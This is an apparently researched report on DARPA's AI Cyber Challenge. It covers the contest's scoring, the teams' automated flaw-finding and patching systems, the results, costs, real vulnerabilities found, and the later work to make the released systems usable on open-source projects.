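This rule is much too lenient toward false reports to reflect a maintainer's experience. A maintainer who gets one false report for every true one may stop reading reports from that source, so a system could do well under the rule and still be a nuisance to the people it was meant to help.

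Teams received no accuracy penalty for a patch that built correctly but broke one of the program's functions, because developers routinely fix such problems after automatic tests reveal them. A second proof of the same flaw also carried no penalty, since extra proofs help to test patches. A redundant patch did count against the team, because somebody would have to review it.

### Scoring an invented flaw

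Suppose a hospital program for reading X-ray images crashes when a file gives a false length for the picture. This is the only flaw in a full scan, which gives the system 12 hours. The system finds a crashing input after three hours. An hour later, the organizers send a scanner's report about the same flaw. At hour six, the system submits a patch and correctly judges the report to be true. Before the deadline, it submits a bundle linking the crashing input, the patch and the report.

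| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof, hour 3 | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch, hour 6 | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Assessment, hour 6 | 1 × (0.5 + 6/16) | 0.875 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |
| Total | | 13.25 |

All four submissions are accurate, so there is no penalty. A system that did everything instantly would have scored 16.

A rival that found the same input at the same moment and did nothing else would get 1.75 points, about an eighth as much.

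If the system also submitted 12 useless patches, only four of its 16 submissions would be accurate. The multiplier would fall to 0.68 and the total to about 9.1, which is still five times the score of the rival that made no mistakes but repaired nothing.

A failed repair lowers the score far more. If the patch doesn't stop the crash, the system loses the 4.5 points for it. The bundle is then also wrong, so it subtracts 0.875 points instead of adding 6.125. Two of the four submissions are now inaccurate, which takes off another 6%. The final score is 1.64, slightly less than the rival got for the proof alone.

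### Why patches earned more than finds

The maximum score for a patch was three times that for a proof. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organizers set the points by how much each result would help a project's developers. A patch solves the problem, whereas a proof only shows that it exists. DARPA had already favored repair in the semifinal, reasoning that this would make people more willing to adopt the systems afterward.

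There is also a security reason to pay more for repair. An attacker can develop a proof of vulnerability into an attack, but has much less use for a system that is good at writing patches. DARPA's choice therefore favored defense somewhat, though the technology could still help attackers because a system usually has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

Teams earned no points for what happened after they produced a patch. No maintainer decided whether to accept it during the contest, and nobody had to install it. In December 2023, DARPA had said that it would reward patches that projects would most likely accept in the real world, and its early scoring included a measure of how easy the code would be to maintain. It dropped that measure before the semifinal so that teams could concentrate on finding and repairing flaws, and the final's formula doesn't include it either. This was a reasonable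 way to run an automatic contest, but it left out the judgment that open-source maintainers have to make about whether to accept a patch.

### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA held the semifinal at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Zhang and colleagues count 42 competing teams, while DARPA (2024) says it received nearly 40 systems. Every system worked on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the SQLite database engine, Jenkins (a tool for building and testing software) and Apache Tika (which extracts text from documents).

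Together, the systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37%) and repaired 15 (25%). They found flaws in all five projects and repaired some in four. Eleven of the repairs were in C code and four in Java. The 25% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA later described it as a share of the flaws the teams had found. The systems repaired about two-thirds of the flaws they found.

These figures combine the results of all the competing systems, so a flaw counted as found if at least one system found it. A maintainer who downloaded any single system should have expected worse results.

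The systems also found a real flaw in SQLite, which DARPA says is used in billions of devices and applications. The team reported it privately to the SQLite project. The discovery showed that the systems could find a flaw the organizers had not planted in old, widely used code, but a single flaw is little evidence of how many such systems would find in ordinary use.

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) gave each system three servers and no internet access, and allowed only language models from an approved list. Teams could not train their own models because DARPA wanted to know what general-purpose ones could do. Only flaws in a marked set of recent changes counted, so the search was narrower than a full scan. The systems in the final had another year of development, larger budgets and different rules, and they found a much larger share of the planted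 flaws. The improvement is real, but the results of the two contests are not directly comparable.

The seven highest-scoring teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

### What changed after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself. This rule held back systems that were good at writing patches but poor at finding flaws. It was also unrealistic, since maintainers often have to repair flaws that other people found. For the final, DARPA let teams submit a patch without having found the flaw, and tested each patch against the inputs that all the teams had found.

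Testing with every team's inputs also made it harder to pass with a superficial patch. A narrow patch can block the one input its author knows about but let a slightly different one through. Trail of Bits, a finalist, expected the new rule to push teams toward repairing the underlying mistake (*Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup*, 2025). However, a narrow patch may still pass if only one team finds a flaw and finds only one way to trigger it.

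For the final, the organizers also stopped penalizing a second proof of the same flaw, which had counted as an error in the semifinal. They were now using every team's proofs to test patches, so extra proofs were useful.

DARPA also rewrote the scoring formula. In the semifinal, the reward for finding flaws grew logarithmically, so each additional find was worth less than the one before, while every patch kept its full value. A separate multiplier could as much as double the score of a team that found and repaired many different types of flaw. The final replaced this with the fixed points for each task and no bonus for variety, which made the scoring easier to follow and let teams see exactly what another repair was worth. The deduction for lateness, the scanner reports and the bundles were new.

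Other changes were practical. With seven teams instead of 42, the organizers could let each team run its system on its own cloud servers and train its own models, as long as it published the models. They also moved the challenges onto OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Preparing each project for the semifinal had taken a lot of engineering work, and OSS-Fuzz already supplied the tools to build and test many open-source projects. The move also made the systems easier to use later, because a system built for OSS-Fuzz needs less adaptation to work on other projects that use the service.

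Finally, DARPA added three unscored rehearsal rounds between April and June 2025. These followed the conditions of the final, including the ban on teams touching their systems once a round had started. Both the teams and the organizers found faults that could have ruined the scored round, which opened on June 26.

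## The AI Cyber Challenge final of August 2025

In the scored round, which began in June 2025, the seven systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. According to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the organizers sent out the work in seven batches, and a system could have eight projects at once. Each system therefore had to decide how much of its $135,000 budget for computing and models to spend on each project. Afterward the organizers checked the patches by hand, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8.

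The software was more varied than in the semifinal. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 open-source projects. The smallest, libexif, reads the data that cameras store in photos and has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analysis tool Wireshark, has 4.9 million. The organizers planted 40 flaws in C programs and 23 in Java programs. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a flaw that already existed in the software.

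The programming language affects how easily a tool can find a flaw. C lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, which often causes a crash that a tool can detect. Java prevents most mistakes of this kind. A typical Java flaw might allow a file from an archive to be unpacked into the wrong folder without crashing the program.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

A system first builds the project and the harnesses that feed data into it, turning source code into a program that runs. Because a faulty program often gives no sign of trouble, the system also adds sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory or does something else forbidden.

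Then it starts fuzzing. A modern fuzzer begins with some sample inputs, called seeds, and changes them at random. If a changed input makes the program run code that it hasn't run before, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further. This takes it deeper into the program, until it reaches a check that random changes almost never pass. In a compressed file, for example, nearly any random change breaks the compression, and the program rejects the file before it reaches the faulty code.

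Language models can help the fuzzer past such obstacles. In six of the seven systems, a model read the code and generated new seed inputs, usually by writing a short Python script to produce them. Some systems requested seeds only at the start, while others also tracked which parts of the program the fuzzer had not reached and prompted a model for inputs that would reach them.

Most systems also had a model read the code and pick out places that might contain flaws. An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and work through many steps, then tried to write an input that would trigger the suspected flaw. It could run the program, look at the result and try again, and in some systems it could also use a debugger. Three teams split this job between two agents, one to find an input that made the program reach the suspect line and the other to make the program crash there.

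The two methods can help each other. An agent's failed attempt may reach the right line and need only a small change to cause a crash, so five of the systems passed such attempts to their fuzzers as seeds. Theori (2025), describing its own system, reports that the fuzzer sometimes used these seeds to crash the program before the agent could. Three systems also gave their agents information about which code the fuzzer had reached.

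A crash becomes a proof of vulnerability once the system reruns the input and gets the same failure. In a delta scan, the system must also check that the older version of the code doesn't crash on that input. It then compares the crash with earlier ones to find duplicates, usually by checking which functions were running at the time. Five planted flaws in Shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, were in the same function and differed only in their line numbers, and some systems treated them as one. If a system instead treats one flaw as several, it writes several patches for it and loses points for the redundant ones.

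The systems then tried to repair the bugs. The line where a program crashes is often far from the mistake that caused the crash, so four of the systems first had an agent explain the cause in a separate step. A model then wrote a patch, and the system rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input. Six of the seven also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model got the error messages and tried again. Finally, four systems worked out the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they had found.

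### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The top three teams put these parts together in very different ways.

Team Atlanta built Atlantis on the principle that any method is worth running if it finds something the others miss. Atlantis ran several fuzzers side by side, because each does better on different code, and added concolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down a chosen path. It had eight repair agents, including two existing open-source ones. The team was large enough to build all this; Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) reports about 30 members, roughly half of them PhD students.

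Using a variety of agents seems to have helped Atlantis repair flaws. Kim and colleagues report that the system submitted patches that passed its own checks for 42 flaws, while its best single agent did so for 29. The comparison somewhat favors the combined system, because that agent tried only 36 of the flaws and some of the logs are missing. But in an earlier test on 22 other flaws, a simple open-source agent called Aider repaired one that the more elaborate agents had failed to repair.

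A Trail of Bits team of eight to ten people built Buttercup. They divided the job into small steps and used a language model only where conventional tools did poorly. Models wrote seeds for standard fuzzers. For each repair, agents worked in a mostly fixed order, and ordinary code decided which one came next. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) gives the patching component as under 6,000 lines of Python. The team avoided expensive reasoning models, on the theory that a cheaper model could handle a small enough problem. Buttercup never submitted a patch for a flaw it couldn't prove.

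Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, gave its agents much more to do. RoboDuck could write a proof without any fuzzing, and used fuzzers mainly as a backup. It began with long lists of possible flaws, some from a model that read the code and some from Infer, a conventional code scanner. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms under Theori's criteria, so RoboDuck first used a model to estimate how likely each report was to be real, at about a tenth of a cent per report. It then sent at most the top fifth to an agent, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, this would cost up to about $1,010, compared with about $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

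Three agents using different models then raced to prove each remaining flaw. Meanwhile, another agent started on the patch without waiting for a proof, which saved time but was riskier. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which compares the teams based on interviews they gave before the results, describes a rule under which Theori would submit up to two unproven patches for every proven one.

The other finalists covered much of the range between these designs. FuzzingBrain used AI to write over 90% of its system's code, and models did most of the searching. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on conventional fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models during the round.

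### The results and the two sets of percentages

The scores, patch accuracy and spending below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of flaws and patches come from Kim and colleagues. Patch accuracy is the share of a team's patches that the organizers accepted, excluding duplicates.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Atlantis) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
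| Trail of Bits (Buttercup) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori (RoboDuck) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

Published sources give two sets of percentages for the contest as a whole. In August 2025 the program's manager, Andrew Carney, said in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). CyberScoop and other outlets reported those figures. The organizers later determined that they had planted only 63 flaws, so DARPA changed the percentages to 86% and 68%, though the numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same.

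The corrected announcement also mistakenly gives 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the systems patched. The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all 63 planted flaws, but 80% of the 54 that the systems found. In the semifinal, the systems patched 68% of the flaws they found, which is the same figure by coincidence. They therefore did get better at repairing what they found, though by less than the announcement suggests.

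As in the semifinal, a flaw counts in these totals if any one of the systems found it. No single system came close to 54. The team figures in the table include both real and planted flaws, so dividing them by 63 overstates the share of planted flaws each team found. The 28 flaws credited to FuzzingBrain include six real ones, according to FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements*.

DARPA also reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal. The announcement doesn't define when timing began. Timing ended at submission, before anyone had reviewed the patch.

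### What the $152 leaves out

The seven systems together had $945,000 to spend and used about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's best-known cost figure is an average of about $152 per task. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

The comparison is much too favorable. Carney's slides define a successful task as a proof, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's report or a bundle linking such items. A bounty usually pays for a real flaw that the company didn't know about. One planted flaw could produce four successful tasks for each of several teams.

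The number of successes also looks too high. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures cover only about 590 submissions excluding duplicates, about 430 of them correct. Duplicate proofs probably explain most of the gap, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the cost is about $830 per success.

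A maintainer would care more about the cost of a correct patch. The seven teams produced 99 of them, including patches by different teams for the same flaw, at an average cost of about $3,600. Theori averaged about $1,600 per patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300. These figures include the cost of searching code and finding flaws that the systems failed to repair, not just the cost of writing patches.

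None of this includes the cost of building the systems. DARPA gave each finalist $2 million after the semifinal, or $14 million in all, and Trail of Bits (2025) says the systems took thousands of hours of research and engineering. It also leaves out the work of the people who prepared the harnesses, checked the patches by hand and reported the real flaws to maintainers. The $152 is closer to the cost of running a finished system on software that someone else has already set up for it. That figure is still useful because anyone can now download the systems without paying for their development, but a project would have to add the cost of its own staff time.

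### Counting the real flaws

DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 18 real flaws, six in C and 12 in Java. They had patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without first producing a proof, and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects, 12 of which the systems had patched. Woeste gives a figure of 27, the number of issues that Ada Logics, a security company, reproduced before reporting them to maintainers.

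None of these sources explains how its figure relates to the others, but the differences probably come from counting different things at different times. DARPA announced its 18 while the private reporting was still under way. The 25 are distinct vulnerabilities, counted after the researchers had gone through all the data. Woeste's 27 are reproducible issues, some of which, such as the errors in Apache POI, turned out not to be security problems under the projects' own rules. Two of the issues may also have had the same cause.

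Even the figure of 25 overstates how many flaws maintainers learned about from the contest. Some projects had already changed the faulty code by the time Ada Logics reproduced the flaw, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found one of the flaws earlier, though the project hadn't fixed it. Adding up the teams' own claims would inflate the number much further by counting some flaws more than once, since other teams also found four of FuzzingBrain's six.

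In a practice round, the organizers gave the teams a version of SQLite and a harness that could run any database command. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* reports that the company's agents found many ways to crash SQLite that nobody had planted. Most had little bearing on security, but at least two mattered for security, and SQLite's developers fixed those two on August 5.

### What language models added to fuzzing

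Fuzzing was already cheap and widely used before the contest, so the new systems are worth funding mainly for what they can do beyond fuzzing. To test what they add, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without language models, on the contest's planted flaws. They presented the study in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

The researchers have a stake in the subject, since some competed for Team Atlanta, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, and the organizers among them came from Kudu Dynamics, which ran the contest for DARPA. ARPA-H paid for the work, with a gift from Team Atlanta, and the fuzzing setup came from Atlantis. But the researchers let all seven teams review drafts, and some findings are unflattering to the contest and to Team Atlanta.

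Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Since the systems found 54 in total, they must have missed two that fuzzing found. Neither the systems nor fuzzing found the remaining seven.

The fuzzers had some help in this test, because the researchers ran them only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw and combined the results of three runs. The contest systems had to search 301 harnesses without knowing which ones mattered. But the fuzzers ran for only up to six hours at a time, and a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more than 34 flaws. The test gives a fair idea of how much of the contest older methods could have handled, but the exact share depends on the setup.

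Of the 22 additional flaws, 15 were in delta scans, where the system knew which code had changed. A model can read a change of a few hundred lines, identify what might go wrong, and write an input aimed at that spot. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also used directed fuzzing, an older technique for steering a fuzzer toward a chosen place in the code, but it found no flaws in delta scans that teams without it had missed. Other flaws could be reached only through compressed input or input in a strict format, such as a PDF containing a form. Compression stops a fuzzer, but a model can write the contents first and then compress them.

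The results of 42-b3yond-6ug suggest that language models deserve only part of the credit for the flaws found in the final. The team found 41, only two fewer than Team Atlanta, with conventional fuzzing and about $1,100 of model use. Models mattered more for Java, and for repairs, where all seven systems used them to write patches. The systems used models from 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

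Some of the planted flaws were easier to spot than the ones attackers look for. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer describes the flaws the organizers added to curl. For one, they added support for an invented protocol, misspelled "totallyfineprotocl", with a crude error in its code. Another flaw copied text of any length into a 64-byte buffer. He found them all rather straightforward and suspected that many current tools would catch them, though he hadn't looked closely at the other projects.

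But the teams also had to write an input that triggered each flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that reaching two of the six flaws in curl took several steps of encoding or encryption, and no system produced a working input for either. Models tended to make a small error at some step, which ruined the final result. The other flaws that nobody found were in a PDF library, where one easily triggered delay kept the fuzzer from reaching them.

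### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, almost 80% more than Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from which systems kept running.

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive in the early batches but then nearly stopped scoring. The likely cause was Wireshark, which had 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each once built, so a system needed about a terabyte of disk space for this one project. A system that didn't manage its disks carefully could run out of space and fail. The researchers could not confirm this, because the teams had chosen which records to send to the organizers.

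The other teams had breakdowns too. The computer that assigned Lacrosse's work ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in how it submitted results, which is why the table shows three correct patches for a team that found 41 flaws. Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI without reporting an error. It could have done worse, because six hours before the deadline the team found a serious fault involving a single line of its system, according to team leader Taesoo Kim in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode.

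Practice rounds had exposed similar problems. In the second, an overlong file name stopped Buttercup after three of 18 challenges. When Trail of Bits later reran the round with the fault fixed, Buttercup succeeded on all 18.

Trail of Bits took second place over Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Theori had more points before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for its many wrong submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Second prize was worth $1.5 million more than third.

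Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic methods would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system a maintainer should choose. In ordinary use, somebody would notice a full disk and restart the program, but the contest banned human help, so systems lost days to small faults. Carney similarly says in the podcast that the scoreboard reflects how the teams did in the contest but not what their systems can do.

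The breakdowns suggest that funders should spend some of their money on routine engineering, because a volunteer who sees one of these systems fail on a large project will probably not take the time to find out why.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can pass every automatic test and still leave the flaw in place. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Atlantis's repair system, notes that the organizers therefore checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. Kim and colleagues report that 42 of Team Atlanta's patches passed its internal tests, but only 31 earned points. The team never learned which ones had failed or why.

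To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents the planted flaws together with inputs that triggered them. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of the agents in Atlantis. Claude Code's patches for 53 of the 63 flaws passed all the automatic checks. Two experts then read the patches that passed and rejected 20 of them, or 38%. They rejected 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval, or 46%.

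An invented example, modeled on errors that the reviewers found in patches for libexif and systemd, shows how this happens. A photo library has a function that clears an entry once the program has finished with it:

```c
void clear_entry(Entry *e) {
    free(e->data);
    e->size = 0;
}
```

The second line gives the entry's memory back to the computer, but `e->data` still holds the old address. If the program uses that address again, it reads whatever is there now, which an attacker may have chosen. Suppose two parts of the library call this function, one that reads thumbnails and one that reads comments. A fuzzer finds that a photo with a damaged thumbnail crashes the program.

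An agent traces the crash to the thumbnail code and adds `e->data = NULL;` there, right after the call to `clear_entry`. It also makes the thumbnail code check for an empty address before reading. The program builds, the damaged photo no longer crashes it, and the project's tests pass. But a photo with a damaged comment still triggers the same mistake by the other route. The correct repair puts the new line inside `clear_entry`, where it protects both routes.

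A second photo with a damaged comment that also crashed the program would have exposed the bad patch, and in the final any team could have supplied one.

Other patches removed the flaw but damaged the program. One, for the image library libavif, caused wrong colors along the edges of pictures, which the project's tests didn't check. Another, for Shadowsocks, made part of the encoding code unreachable.

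The best contest systems did better than the two agents on their own. About 16% of Team Atlanta's counted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish had only 11 patches, but all were correct, and its system had fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. Only 23% of FuzzingBrain's patches and 32% of Theori's were correct, mostly because each system submitted a burst of bad patches on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the repaired program or have a model criticize the patch.

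Patching without a proof can also work. The five Shadowsocks flaws were the same mistake repeated in one long function, and three systems repaired some flaws they had never triggered because they recognized the pattern.

Incorrect patches make a system look safer than it is. In the earlier calculation for a system with 100 flaws, the weaker attacker had a 39% chance of finding a usable one when defenders had a 90% chance of repairing each flaw first. If a fifth of those repairs are wrong, the chance of a correct repair falls to 72%, and the attacker's chance of success rises to 76%. The defenders would still think they had repaired about 90 flaws, so nobody would be working on the 18 or so with bad patches.

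Someone therefore has to check the patches by hand, which costs more than generating them. Zhang and colleagues paid about $120 in model usage to generate patches with Claude Code and $222 with MultiRetrieval, and checking each set took a person-week.

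## From competition code to repaired software, 2025 to 2026

The final left DARPA with a list of possible flaws in real-world software, and someone had to check which were genuine before contacting the maintainers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation initiative that had advised the contest's organizers, gave the job to the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security work for open-source projects. OSTIF chose the company Ada Logics, which reproduced 27 issues. Kudu Dynamics and the competing teams helped confirm them.

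### The real flaws from the final

Woeste of OSTIF writes that maintainers were to hear about an issue only after someone had verified it. In several cases the report came with a patch written by one of the systems. Woeste names six affected projects, including curl, Shadowsocks and a program for converting health data. The list seems incomplete, since it leaves out Apache POI, which Woeste uses as an example elsewhere in the account.

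Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 issues the maintainers fixed because of these reports. The number must be below 27, because some issues did not count as security flaws under a project's own rules, as at Apache POI, and some projects had already changed the faulty code.

Some of the early repairs may still have resulted from the contest. Woeste thinks projects rediscovered certain bugs because the AIxCC teams had given them the fuzzing harnesses before Ada Logics finished checking the findings. A maintainer who ran a donated harness could find a bug before the report about it arrived. A count of accepted reports would exclude such repairs.

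Woeste's main lesson is that before reporting anything, a system should check a project's documentation for which kinds of bug the project treats as security problems. That might have avoided the work on the Apache POI findings, and it should take little effort.

The process looked less orderly to at least one maintainer, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg. When he wrote *AIxCC curl details* in late October 2025, more than ten weeks after DARPA announced the results, he had seen little from the competing teams about their work and was still waiting for details of some of their scans of curl. He pieced together what the organizers had done to his code from an incomplete public website. He was puzzled that one curl challenge on the site listed no vulnerabilities. It was probably one of the eight challenges in which the organizers had planted nothing.

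Stenberg also suspected that the hard part for the teams was separating the planted flaws from the many other things their tools reported. He had recently dealt with a similar list of more than 600 potential issues, which the security company ZeroPath had given the curl project.

### $1.4 million for work on real projects

On the day of the results, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who put their systems to work on real software that matters to critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, teams proposed open-source projects to search, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers. Each of the seven finalists could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project, so a team needed results in at least 20 projects to collect the full amount.

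The new money partly corrected for the contest's scoring, which had given no points for anything that happened after a system submitted its patch. But the money came to only about 5% of the $29.5 million in contest prizes.

When the paid phase ended in March 2026, the teams' total stood at 83 flaws. They came from over 30 projects, some open-source and some commercial, among them Redis, SQLite, Linux and Android. DARPA paid out $830,000, or 59% of the money available.

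These figures are hard to reconcile with the rules. The payout comes to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which suggests that DARPA paid for each one. If it paid per project, up to $10,000 each, it would have needed at least 83 projects to spend $830,000. Perhaps the limit applied to each team, so that several teams could collect for work on the same project. Cybersecurity Dive may also have described the limit imprecisely.

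No published source explains why $570,000 was left over. The caps may be part of the reason, because money that a weak team failed to earn could not go to a strong one. Lacrosse, for example, had found only one flaw in the final. Another possible reason is that there were 20 sets of maintainers to deal with in about seven months. The leftover money isn't in itself a sign of failure, since a prize is supposed to pay only for results, not for reports that no maintainer wants.

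The figure of 83 counts flaws found, and Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of them the projects repaired. The $10,000 DARPA paid per flaw is a more realistic price than the $152 per task it advertised after the final, because it is for flaws in software that people use. That price does not include the millions DARPA had already spent on getting the systems built.

### Released code that few people could run

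All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required. In March 2026, more than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Most of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta and were presenting their own remedy, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But they had examined the code of all seven systems, and their findings were as unfavorable to Team Atlanta's winning entry as to any other.

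The main obstacle was that the teams had built their systems around the Microsoft Azure cloud machines DARPA gave every team, and the organizers shut that environment down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 of these machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and it added more machines through Azure as it ran. Four teams have since released a version or a guide for running their systems locally, but Atlantis had neither.

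Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting parts from scratch, such as software that limits spending on language models. A system without working limits can spend more than $1,000 an hour. When an AI company changes how its models accept requests, someone has to update each system separately.

Finally, nobody could easily take one part out of a system and use it elsewhere. A maintainer who wanted to use Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's repair agents would have had to rebuild one system's components inside the other.

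Zhang and colleagues note that the contest gave systems hundreds of dollars to spend on each challenge so that money wouldn't limit the research, while a volunteer needs a cheap tool that runs on one computer. They suggest that future contests add a category with tight resource limits and plan for adoption with open-source communities from the start. At AIxCC, by contrast, OpenSSF advised the organizers but kept away from the teams to keep the contest fair, so the people who knew the maintainers and the people who built the tools had to introduce themselves to each other after it was over.

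The release rule got the systems published but did not provide for their maintenance. By May 2026, only two of the seven were still active, three showed no activity, and the owners had archived the other two, according to Chin (2026), in slides also titled *OSS-CRS*. Prize funding predictably leads to this, because the last payment arrives when the contest ends and maintenance begins.

### How OSS-CRS works

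Team Atlanta's remedy is OSS-CRS, a framework for running other people's cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. The user supplies a project in OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 open-source projects already use. A single settings file lists the systems to run and limits each one's processors, memory and spending on AI models.

The framework first builds the systems' own tools, which it can reuse on later projects. It then compiles the project with the extra checks each system needs and starts all the systems together. Every request to a language model goes through a gateway, which blocks further requests once a system has spent its budget.

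The systems exchange work only through a shared folder. Each adds its seeds, crashing inputs, suspected flaws and patches, and takes what it can use from the others. One team's fuzzer can therefore find a crash for another team's agent to repair. If one system fails, the others keep running. To run the usual tests on a patch, the framework starts from a saved copy of the compiled project and rebuilds only the parts that changed.

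Moving the three flaw-finding parts of Atlantis to the framework took a little over eight person-days in all, not counting work on the framework itself. The researchers dropped some components, including concolic execution, which had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

They then tried Atlantis on eight projects, giving it half of one 32-core machine, up to 24 hours and $50 of model use for each project. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. That is at most $40 of model use per bug, though people also reviewed every patch before sending it. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports.

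The trial shows that the contest technology can work without the contest's cloud, but not whether combining systems from different teams finds more flaws, a question the researchers left for later. The evidence on combining patches is better. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20 to 40% of them wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. Collecting patches from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct did at least as well as the best single system. This reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, so Diecks still wants a person to check each patch.

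### A home at OpenSSF

Diecks manages OpenSSF's work on AIxCC. OpenSSF set up a special interest group on cyber reasoning systems in the autumn of 2025. The former competitors meet there every two weeks to show each other the bugs they have found and discuss how projects received their reports. OpenSSF took in OSS-CRS as a project in April 2026 and also hosts FuzzingBrain's system.

In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks says some projects found it too aggressive when a team's first contact was an AI-written patch submitted directly as a proposed change. The group suggested starting with a report that explains what the system found and how, with the patch attached. For a serious flaw, the report would have to be private.

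In April 2026, OSS-CRS still needed work before it could serve other people's projects routinely. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) listed the flaw-finding parts of all the finalists' systems as integrated, but work on running the framework remotely had stalled while the developers waited for a cloud account. They still had to choose which projects to search, and they had no way to sort crashes before anyone tried to repair them. They added a way to sort crashes soon afterward, and in June they proposed a way for an AI agent to write harnesses, which limit the framework because it can search only code that a harness reaches.

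By July the developers were comparing OSS-CRS with a newer way of working, and one of them had run searches with and without the framework. According to notes from July 13, security researchers tend to look for one kind of bug across many projects, and an AI agent can now do the same. OSS-CRS, like the contest, handled one project at a time. It couldn't carry lessons from one project to the next, resume an interrupted search with its context intact or choose its own targets. Two weeks later the developers were working on passing results from one run to the next.

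So the framework may preserve designs from 2025 that better models have made less useful. Its budget limits and patch tests should stay useful longer, because new agents need them as much as old ones do, and the framework already accepts Claude Code as a repair system.

### Finds, confirmations and repairs

Outside the contest, a flaw counts for something only when the maintainer agrees that it is one. Woeste's account from May 2026 gives full figures for two teams:

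| Team | Projects | Found | Confirmed | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 26 | 62 | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 16 | 25 | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) |

Of the 17 confirmed flaws that Team Atlanta found, eight had fixes in progress. The team 42-b3yond-6ug reported another 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other programs, but Woeste doesn't say what happened to those. Some of the two teams' finds are probably also among the 83 that DARPA rewarded, so adding the figures would count them twice.

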